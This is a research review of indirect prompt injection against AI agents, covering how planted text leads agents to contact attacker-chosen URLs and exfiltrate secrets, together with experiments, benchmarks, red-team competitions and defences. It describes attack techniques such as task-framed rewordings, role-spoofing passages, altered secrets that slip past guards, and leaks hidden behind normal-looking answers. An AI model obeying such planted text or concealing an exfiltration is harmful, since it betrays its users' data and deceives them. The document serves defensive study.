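# Evidence that AI agents can be steered to unintended URLs and APIs, and how well network restrictions prevent it

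## How an agent comes to send a request nobody intended

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools and read their results. Agents search the web, sort email and write code. In most of this work, they read text written by strangers and can also send requests over a network. Someone who can place text where an agent will read it can therefore sometimes make the agent contact an address they choose. The address that receives a request is its endpoint, such as a web page's URL or an API, the interface through which one program uses another. A request is unintended if neither the user nor the operator meant the agent to contact that endpoint or send those contents.

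In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Security researchers worry most about exfiltration, which means sending private data to a party not entitled to it.

### From a question to a network request

Suppose a user gives an agent the address of a web page about garden sheds and asks for a summary. The software around the model first assembles a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, some facts about the machine, and then the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that software carries out. In this case, it produces a call to fetch the page. The software contacts the website, appends the page's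 text to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The loop stops when the model writes a reply. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn.

When the software appends the page about sheds, any text planted in the page enters the same prompt as the user's question. If that text includes an instruction for AI systems to open a second address, the model may produce a fetch call to that address on its next run. The call uses the same tool and format as the first one, so nothing in the loop itself marks it as suspect, and the software sends the request. The user still gets a summary about sheds, which is quite possibly accurate.

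*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "exposure state" for the agent's context at the first step that includes the planted text, which is the earliest point at which a monitor could detect the injection. The agent's behavior after that point varies because a model's output is partly random. To measure this variation, the paper replays an episode up to the exposure state and lets the agent continue several times from an identical prompt. The same page can steer an agent in one run and fail in the next, so studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions.

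An assistant may also load a page the user did not choose, because many assistants automatically preview any link that comes up in conversation. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a preview adds the page's title and metadata to the prompt, even though the user has not asked for them or seen them.

### Why the model cannot dependably tell instructions from data

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application retrieves outside text, processing that text is comparable to running a stranger's program. They classified the attacks by how the text arrives (a page found by a search, an email, a passage the user copies and pastes) and by what it achieves,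 from data theft and fraud to making a service unusable. Their demonstrations worked on Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. The classification is still used, though the demonstrations only show what worked on systems from 2023.

The wider term, prompt injection, dates from 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining it by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its maker's rules.

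Web developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database in a form that it never executes. Language models have no equivalent defence against prompt injection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text) and predicts the next one, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

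Developers try to supply the missing boundary with labels. Each item in the Codex prompt has a role, and the system's instructions take priority over the developer's, which take priority over the user's. Models are trained to respect these labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation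 relabelled as user input. The scores therefore depended mainly on the wording of the passages and very little on their labels.

That example is one conversation with one model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern on other models. They also found that across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. They measured the confusion before the model produced any output. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation that planted text works when it sounds like the user.

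OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that most of the known attacks on ChatGPT fail because training leads the model to refuse. A model may refuse because it identifies the text as coming from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current defences depend mostly on resemblance, which gives little protection against new wording. So training can make unintended requests rare, but we can't rule them out.

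### The routes by which a request can leave

A model produces only text, and it reaches the network through the software around it. Several routes begin with a tool call. A fetch tool retrieves the contents of a URL. A browser the agent controls can also follow links and submit forms. According to Willison, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a doctored online guide could lead Google's Antigravity coding tool to send credentials to a malicious site through its browser. A shell lets the agent run commands on a computer, including programs that can access the network. Agents can also write to connected services through their APIs, often using MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

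Connected services are hard to restrict because the destination can be one the user relies on every day. Willison describes a weakness in GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed this code. A rule that allowed access to GitHub would have permitted all of those steps.

A safeguard also may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

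A request can also be sent without a tool call. If the model's reply includes the address of an image, the chat window may load that address to display the image. It may also load a link to preview it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that such requests can run in the background without the user noticing. A plain link takes longer because the user has to click it.

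Looking up a hostname also creates outgoing traffic. Before a computer can contact a host by name, it generally has to query the domain name system (DNS) for the matching numerical address. Lan and colleagues list DNS among the channels they did not test.

An agent that can only read web pages can still send out information, because the URL it requests can contain that information. A website's operator receives the full URL of each page that visitors request, and websites commonly keep those URLs in their logs. An OpenAI help page gives a harmless example, a link to a car-search service with the user's location already filled in. Following the link may help the user find a car, but it also reveals to the service that the user lives in London. Exfiltration through a URL works the same way, except that the user would have kept the data private and the attacker chose the recipient.

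### Two older ideas: the confused deputy and server-side request forgery

Computer security researchers called this kind of mistake a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

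Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and could not indicate which one it was using. The code was correct until somebody granted the compiler an extra permission, much as a safe agent can become unsafe when its user connects another tool. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so that each action uses one specific authority.

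An agent resembles the compiler in that it has its user's access to mail, files and the network while it processes text from people who have none. MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault as forwarding a request without preserving its original source. The fault becomes a vulnerability when the intermediary has access that the attacker lacks and the attacker can get it to forward a request it was never meant to send. However, Lan and colleagues observe that the classic deputy is unclear about whom it is serving, while an agent may be serving its user throughout and misunderstand what the user wanted. David C says engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the realistic aim is to limit the damage.

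Server-side request forgery is a more specific form of the same fault. MITRE's *CWE-918* defines it as a server retrieving a URL it received from elsewhere without making sure that the request goes where it should. The usual danger is that an attacker can reach places closed to outsiders, such as a company's internal network, because the request appears to come from the trusted server. MITRE now marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI products. One case it lists is a framework for building language-model applications, in which prompt injection let an attacker force the service to retrieve any URL.

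An attacker steers an agent's request indirectly, by planting text that influences what the model enters in the address field. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) therefore concludes that developers of MCP servers must treat every parameter of a tool call as untrusted, even though the call comes from the user's own agent. The document is an Internet-Draft from June 2026 and still a work in progress.

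### When an unintended request becomes data theft

Users can check their own set-up against Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed nearly all the product weaknesses on a long list, usually by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. But users who combine tools from different makers can recreate all three conditions, and no vendor is in a position to stop that.

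The test covers only data theft, but an agent with no private data can still send a forged request into an internal network. OpenAI uses a broader scheme that combines a source (a way to influence the system) with a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party).

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

Reports of "successful" attacks count different events. Four of them need separate evidence.

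| Outcome | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts a request | A record of the tool call |
| The request leaves | A record of network traffic, made outside the model |
| The request carries private data | The secret, or part of it, in the address or body |
| Someone receives the data | A record at the receiving end |

*The Framing Gap* (2026) measures attempts to send requests. As a sensible precaution, its sending tool is a mock that records the model's call without opening a connection, so no request could leave. The paper counts a trial as a leak if the call contains a dummy secret and names an untrusted host. It also counts a trial as a leak if the secret appears in the agent's reply, even if the agent attempted no request.

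Lan and colleagues recorded attempted requests separately from those that arrived, and the two counts can differ widely. They used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, and placed the secret directly in its prompt. With a host allowlist in force (a rule that permits only named hosts), the agent attempted the forbidden request in all 30 runs but no request got out, so the attack success rate would be 100% if measured by tool calls and zero if measured by traffic. A request can also arrive without the secret. In one undefended configuration, 29 of 30 runs reached the experimenters' server, but the first request contained secret data in only 26. The experimenters owned that server, so they could read whatever reached it. Outside a laboratory, secret data may reach a host without reaching the attacker, for instance if the attacker cannot read that host's logs.

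Since nobody can guarantee what a model will do with planted text, David C advises designers to put more weight on safeguards that do not rely on a model. One such safeguard is an egress restriction, a rule that limits which requests may leave. Software outside the model applies the rule after the agent attempts a request and before the request is sent. The rule may check only the host, as an allowlist does, or the whole address, as an exact-URL check does.

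## Laboratory experiments that record the outgoing request

In a laboratory, researchers can control the page an agent reads, the secret it holds and the server set up to receive its request. They can then compare what the agent tried to send with what arrived. Lan and colleagues at eBay published an experiment of this kind in February 2026, run entirely on their own machines.

### A small agent that usually obeyed the page

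Each run began with the same harmless request to summarise a web page. Software loaded the page's title, description and text into the prompt of a Qwen2.5 7B agent, alongside made-up secrets. The researchers varied which of four places on the page held their planted text, whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the text asked for the secret in one request or in pieces over several. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

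The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The position of the text on the page made little difference. With instructions to send a single request, the agent sent one in 238 of 240 runs. With instructions to send several, it sent at least one in 185 of 240, about 77%. Lan and colleagues think the longer instructions failed more often because each extra step gave the model another chance to make a mistake.

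In 95% of the successful attacks, or roughly 400 runs, the secret leaked only through network traffic and the agent's final answer looked normal. Neither a user reading that answer nor a safety test that scores only the model's final text would have detected the leak.

The researchers also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted their server. This suggests that the planted text caused the requests, but less strongly than it may seem, because the harmless pages presumably never mentioned the server and the agent would have had to guess its address.

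One set of figures in the paper can't be right. To measure how much data got out, the researchers define

$$\text{Leak@}k = \frac{\text{runs in which any of the first } k \text{ requests contains secret data}}{\text{all runs}}$$

For the runs that split the secret into pieces, the paper reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%. Out of 240 runs, that would mean 63 leaked in the first request but only 38 leaked in the first three. These figures can't both be right, because the first three requests include the first.

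The same data are puzzling in a second way. The paper counts any fragment of the secret as a leak, and 185 of these runs sent something, yet only 63 count as leaking in the first request. Perhaps the scoring missed short fragments. The 73% reduction in Leak@1 that the paper claims for splitting the secret is therefore a poor measure of how much data escaped. The share of runs in which every piece arrived would be more useful, but the paper defines this measure without giving a value. The count of 423 is unaffected because it comes from the server's record of requests.

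The rate for a given product could be higher or lower than 88%. Lan and colleagues describe their set-up as favourable to the attacker, because the secret was in the prompt and the standing instructions were minimal. But they also call their rates a lower bound, because the planted text was simple. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better, but the researchers tested none, to avoid breaching providers' terms of service.

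*The Framing Gap*, from a second laboratory, tested the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, which leaked its secret in 10% of trials with plainly worded attacks. That agent had a rule to keep the secret confidential, and its trials differed in other ways too. The gap between 10% and 88% suggests that the set-up can matter as much as the model.

### What stopped the requests

Lan and colleagues then tested each defence 30 times on one of the easiest configurations, with the text in the body of the page and a single request.

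| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted a request | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Host allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive keywords | 23.3% | 0% |
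| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

Even when warned to obey only the user and to treat web content as data, the agent followed the page's instructions in 20 of 30 runs. Delimiters, which mark the page's text as untrusted, had no effect by themselves. Adding them to the warning reduced the count from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

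The host allowlist gives the clearest result, but the test was easy because the researchers' server was plainly not one of the four permitted hosts. An attacker who can use a permitted host is harder to stop, and real allowlists have failed this way.

The results for the two content filters are harder to accept. These filters act after the model has written its tool call, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the entropy filter, which looks for strings as random as a typical password or API key. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings while the filter was active, but they don't describe any way the model could have known about the filter.

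Their explanation for the keyword filter has a similar problem. They suggest that the model sometimes changed the form of the secret, so the filter did not trigger. But those requests should then have reached the server, and none did. A fault in how the test counted attempts might explain both rows. Until somebody repeats the test, the zeros for content filters are weak evidence.

### When the request looks like part of the task

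*The Framing Gap*, published in August 2026, tests whether an agent still resists an attack when the attack is reworded. The agent summarises a page while holding a secret that it may send to only one trusted host. In each trial, it reads a clean page and a poisoned one. The attack counts as successful only if the agent leaks the secret after reading the poisoned page but not after reading the clean one, which excludes agents that would have leaked it anyway.

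The researchers began with ten kinds of plainly worded attack and ran each 20 times on their main models. OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials. The smaller gpt-4o-mini leaked in 10% of trials, all from a single kind of attack that worked every time.

They then reworded the planted text so that sending the secret looked like part of the task. Of seven rewordings, two worked on gpt-4o in every trial, three worked in some trials, and two never worked. Which rewordings worked differed by model, and one that always worked on gpt-4o never worked on gpt-4o-mini.

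| Model | Leaks with plain wordings | Leaks with reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and four are small enough to run on a personal computer. The last column averages results from eight pages, including one with the original, plain approach. Mistral 7B does not fit the pattern, which the researchers treat as an unexplained anomaly.

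These percentages depend heavily on which pages the researchers wrote. When they paraphrased one of the effective wordings five ways, success on gpt-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. They calculate that an attacker who tried three such paraphrases would have a 96% chance of at least one working, but this assumes the attacker already has a wording that works. Thirteen new pages that the researchers wrote from scratch produced no leaks in 130 trials. The results still show that some wordings work reliably on a model that ignores plain ones, but the averages are a poor guide to how often a typical attacker would succeed.

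The results also varied a good deal by chance. The same test on gpt-4o produced 64 leaks in 160 trials in one run and 51 in another.

### Did the model break its confidentiality rule?

To test whether the rewording worked by overriding the confidentiality rule in gpt-4o's instructions, the researchers removed the rule. Plain attacks still failed every time. Reworded attacks succeeded in 38.1% of trials without the rule and 31.9% with it, a smaller difference than the one between the two identical tests. The rule was barely affecting the model's behaviour, so the rewording had little to override. The researchers conclude that the model sent the secret because the request read like a step in its job.

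A stricter rule helped, but how much depended on its exact wording. When the researchers listed forbidden ways of passing on the secret and added a ban on doing so "in any form", gpt-4o leaked it in none of 120 trials. When they kept a list but dropped the catch-all phrase, it leaked the secret in 39 of 80.

When the researchers asked gpt-4o-mini only to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret, it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and none of the clean ones. They note that this score is a best case, because their question told the model what to look for.

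### Defences that ignore the wording

*The Framing Gap* also compares defences on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B. Reworded attacks succeeded in 21.2% of trials with no defence, 38.8% when the page's text was put in a separate input channel, and 32.5% with SecAlign, a published defence that fine-tunes a model to ignore planted instructions. Neither defence came close to stopping the attacks. These are single tests, and the researchers warn against ranking the three conditions, so the results don't establish that SecAlign made matters worse.

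SecAlign was working as intended during this test. It resisted a standard injection of the type it was designed for in all 20 trials, while the unprotected model followed the injection in all 20. However, SecAlign was trained on text tasks, and the researchers used it to protect an agent with tools. It failed because its training did not generalise to tool use, as Ye and colleagues' account of current defences would predict.

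Splitting the agent in two worked much better. A planner wrote the tool calls but never saw the page, while a reader saw the page but never held the secret. Reworded attacks succeeded in none of 80 trials, and the split agent still produced an adequate summary of a clean page in nine cases out of ten. Splitting would probably reduce performance more in tasks where the next step depends on what the page says, since the planner can't read it. The paper mentions one slip by the planner in 100 trials, which is hard to reconcile with the zero successes it reports for plain attacks.

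The researchers acknowledge that a host allowlist also scores 0% by definition, since it forbids the calls that the paper counts as outgoing leaks. The 30 allowlist runs by Lan and colleagues are therefore the only real measurement of an allowlist in these two papers.

The researchers also built a guard that searched outgoing calls for the secret and blocked any that would carry it to an untrusted host. They tested it with planted instructions for gpt-4o to send the secret in an altered form. A guard that looked for the exact secret reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then extended the guard to reverse the alterations they had thought of, and it caught all of those. When they tried three alterations they had held back, the secret got past the guard in 20 of 60 trials. This is a better test of content filters than the eBay test, and it suggests that such filters mainly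 catch what their designers anticipated.

### What 0 leaks in 48 trials can rule out

The same researchers tested four of their pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret. The secret did not leak in any of the 48 valid trials, although some of these pages had worked every time on gpt-4o through OpenAI's API. These trials alone do not establish that the product was immune.

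Even if the true leak rate were a few per cent, 48 trials could easily pass without a leak. The paper quantifies this with a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

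where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With no leaks, $\hat{p} = 0$ and the upper end simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{48 + 3.84} \approx 0.074$$

The true leak rate could be as high as 7.4%. At that rate, each trial would pass without a leak with probability 0.926, and all 48 trials would do so with probability $0.926^{48}$, or about 2.5%, which is unlikely but possible. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the researchers would have needed about 380 trials without a leak.

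The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of a leak. But that chance can vary from 0% to 100% depending on the wording, so the interval applies at best to the four pages tested, and not to other pages an attacker could write.

A more basic limit is that the researchers counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and they connected no outside services, so the test couldn't detect a secret that left in a network request. It also couldn't show why ChatGPT resisted the attack, though the researchers list possible reasons, including a different underlying model, a filter on web pages and stricter standing instructions.

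Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, report that their server logged a request from ChatGPT carrying fictitious personal data in February 2026. This was a proof of concept and does not establish a success rate.

### Agents that misjudge who is speaking

Ye and colleagues tested data theft by agents as part of their work on role confusion. They gave each agent a shell and a file of simulated credentials, then asked it to summarise a web page. They used six OpenAI models from 2025: o4-mini, three sizes of GPT-5, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They tested each model on 100 pages in two versions, one with an ordinary planted command and one with the command plus a passage designed to make the model misidentify the source of the text.

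The ordinary command succeeded in 26% of cases on gpt-oss-20b and in no more than 2% on the other five models. Adding the passage raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all six. A model can therefore seem nearly immune in one test and fail most of the time in another where the attacker has the same goal.

Ye and colleagues attribute the jump to role confusion, the tendency described earlier to judge a passage by how it sounds rather than by its label. In a related chat test, they reworded the added passages in ordinary language but kept the arguments. Success fell from 61% to 10%, so the arguments alone can't explain most of the original success.

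The main text of the paper describes success as uploading the file to a remote server. But according to the appendix, a second model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had attempted the upload, so the percentages include attempts that failed. Although the test that linked confusion with success included 1,000 attempts, it used only gpt-oss-20b, the easiest of the six models to steer with an ordinary command.

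In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, a follow-up on newer models, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) modified the earlier explanation. They found that models infer the source of a passage from its structure as well as its content, and that the weight given to each differs between models. A model they trained to resist misleading content was still misled by structure. This may be why models that now withstand many attacks can still mistake a tool's output for a message from their user.

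As a baseline, Edelman and colleagues first measure how often a model carries out a test task when the user asks for it directly. They then measure how often it does so when the same request arrives in a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of direct requests and 29.7% of those in tool results. It declined most of the tasks, but the source of the request seemed to make no difference. The researchers could insert any characters into the tool result, whereas some real tools would filter some of them out.

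### When the agent runs somebody else's code

Some attacks don't need a planted instruction. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real open-source projects in which the researchers have hidden code that sends out a secret. The agent only has to run that code in the course of its work. A server inside the test environment records outgoing requests, and an attack counts only if a request arrives containing the secret.

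The main test comprised 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. The result depended strongly on what the user had asked for:

| User's request | Runs in which the secret arrived |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Zhu and colleagues think that an agent asked to run tests treats the test files as something to execute, while an agent asked to install a project is more inclined to inspect its configuration. Agents running tests also warned their users less often. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination they tried.

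The agents in this study could act without asking for approval, so the rates don't apply to users who review each command. The study also doesn't show what an egress restriction would have done. In principle, it should help as much here as elsewhere, because a rule on network traffic applies whether the model or a hidden script chose the address.

### What made-up secrets and mock tools can show

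These experiments use made-up secrets, and many use mock tools. A mock tool's record is good evidence of what request the model generated. It can't show whether a real product would have sent the request, because that depends on the software around the model.

A made-up secret also simplifies the problem. In the two experiments with a secret in the prompt, the agent didn't have to find the secret, and the task had no proper use for it. A real access token usually has to go to one service and no other. *The Framing Gap* calls this the harder case and leaves it for later work. It also notes that a guard can spot a random string unusually easily without false alarms, whereas a real secret might be an ordinary phrase.

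Tests with mock tools can understate or overstate how well an attack works. *GitInject* (2026) compares simulated benchmarks with real runs of agents in the automated pipelines that build and test software. In some cases, the agent followed a planted instruction to look up a credential, but the mock tool had none to return, so the simulation recorded a failed attack. The real pipeline returned a live credential. In others, the simulation lacked protections that block the attack in practice. The researchers selected tasks to expose such differences, so the comparison does not measure how often they occur.

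In a small pilot in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), models called tools at the same rate, 84.7%, across 320 paired tasks, whether the tools were simulated or real. The pilot used only OpenAI models and no planted text, and the paper says that it doesn't validate simulated tools for injection tests. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash's apparent 95% rejection rate for injections was misleading, because the model hardly called any tools and so had few chances to do harm.

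Other errors come from the test software. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of one benchmark in which 39 of 43 planted texts never reached the agent. The benchmark still counted those trials as attacks, which can make an agent look safer than it is. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool that the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. This can make an agent look less safe than it is.

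The scoring rule can change a result as much as the choice of model. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, scored the same 14,294 trials on 29 models in three ways. The trials involved deleting files with a simulated tool, not sending requests. The average success rate was 1.21% under the rule set in advance, 12.9% under a broader rule chosen after seeing the data, and 20.2% if any deletion counted. Leong reported only the lowest figure in the first version of the paper and withdrew that presentation in the second.

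*LivePI* (2026) tested an agent called OpenClaw under conditions closer to real use. The researchers installed it on a rented server with a live browser, test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small real balance. They argue that simulations reveal less about agents that have saved files, past conversations and real accounts. Because requests from such an agent can leave the server, the test covers the surrounding software as well as the model. The private files were simulated because a successful attack would have sent real ones to a stranger.

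## Benchmarks, competitions and developers' own tests

Laboratory experiments usually test a few models on a few pages. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and attacks so people can compare the scores. Competitions and developers' own tests also search for new attacks. The results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives attack success rates from 0% to 91% for the older Claude Opus 5.

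### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024, and many later tests build on it. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the team messaging service Slack, and gives the agent tools to read and change data in each.

Each test case pairs a user task with a planted task. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while text in one of those emails tells it to send calendar entries to an external server. After the run, a short program inspects the simulated data to check which of the two tasks the agent completed. This gives two scores:

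$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{test cases in which the agent completed the planted task}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{\text{test cases in which the agent completed the user's task}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

Both scores matter, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes another control, in which the agent receives each planted task as a direct user request. If the agent still fails, it may have appeared to resist the attack only because it couldn't do the task.

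Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe 97 user tasks and 629 test cases in *AgentDojo*, and acknowledge that their attacks were relatively simple. A program checks the results, which avoids the errors a second model might make as a judge. But like other tests with mock tools, AgentDojo can show only what the agent tried to send, not whether an egress restriction would have stopped it.

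Researchers also use AgentDojo to test defences. *StepGuard* (2026) adds a second model that checks each tool call before it runs, and measures both scores. It repeats the test on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark by Li and colleagues with longer tasks in areas such as shopping and GitHub. Some of the outside instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent can't do well by ignoring all of them.

InjecAgent (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), published a few months before AgentDojo, has 1,054 test cases and divides planted tasks into those that harm the user directly and those that steal private data. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of cases, and nearly twice as often when the researchers strengthened the wording. The attacks were fixed in advance, and the model is now several generations old.

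### From 11% to 81% with new attacks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed early on how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI first published in January 2025, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model was among the most resistant to the attacks in AgentDojo, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time.

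With the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team developed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not designed them for.

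Both tests used the same model, so the 11% mostly measured how well it resisted familiar attacks. The held-back tasks also show that the team had not simply tuned its text to particular user requests.

CAISI also added planted tasks that AgentDojo lacked. One told the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted URL, and another told it to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. Across five planted tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but the rates differed widely. The agent often ran the untrusted program but seldom completed a longer task that involved emailing out five files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Lan and colleagues' small agent also failed more often when the planted text asked for several steps, so a single request to an outside address is one of the easier things to get an agent to do.

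### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers to run a much larger search for attacks, with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could fill one slot in content the agent was about to read, such as an email or a code file. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew the exact action they had to cause. They could watch how the agent responded, revise their text and try again. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user.

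The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. The organisers had also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models. However, a skilled attacker could achieve a higher rate, because the denominator includes rough early drafts and attempts by beginners.

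The concealment rule also lowers the count of successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only roughly half of these counted as successes, because the reply also had to meet the judges' criteria. The 16% figure is more relevant to unintended requests, since data that has been sent out can't be recovered, whether or not the agent mentions sending it.

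In one planted task, the agent had to mark an important email as read so that the user would miss a deadline. In others, it had to insert a security hole into code. Anthropic lists stealing private data among the goals in the benchmark that Gray Swan later built from such competitions. The headline rates combine all these goals, so they don't measure how often an agent contacts an outside address.

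After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, a much less resistant model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a weakness in a strong model can therefore often exploit it on other models, without knowing which one a victim uses.

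More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that organisations could use such comparisons to choose a model, which seems sensible given how much the models differed.

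### Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models

Gray Swan built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its competitions, selecting ones that worked on several models. The attacks are fixed, and the scores estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given number of tries. Anthropic's September 2026 card reports the latest scores.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
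| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models targeted in the competitions, because attackers had often tailored their texts to those models.

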